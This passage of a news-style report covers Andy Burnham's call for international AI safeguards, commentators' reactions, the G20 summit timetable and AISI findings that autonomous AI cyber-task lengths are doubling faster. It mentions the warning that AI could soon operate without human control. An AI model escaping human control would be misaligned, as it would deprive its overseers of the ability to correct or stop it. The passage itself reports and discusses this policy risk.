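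Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, criticised Burnham for taking so long to treat AI as a serious problem, according to The Week. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, wanted Britain to consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This would give the second guardrail some legal force before other countries agreed to it, though an American developer could respond by delaying its British launches.

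In *The Guardian*, Robert Booth compared Burnham's ambition with Harold Macmillan's role as a go-between for John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. Macmillan pressed for a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1963 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but Burnham has not yet asked the United States and China to stop anything.

Trump is due to host the G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December, when Britain will receive the presidency. AISI plans to publish its proposed standards before the Miami summit. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until then and wants international work to begin straight away.

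His timetable leaves plenty of time for further advances. ITPro reported that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months. If it doubled every five months, the length would increase more than fivefold between Burnham's appearance before MPs and the Manchester summit. The AISI directors also thought AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably during 2027, so the leaders may sign an agreement on human control after the acceleration that prompted it.
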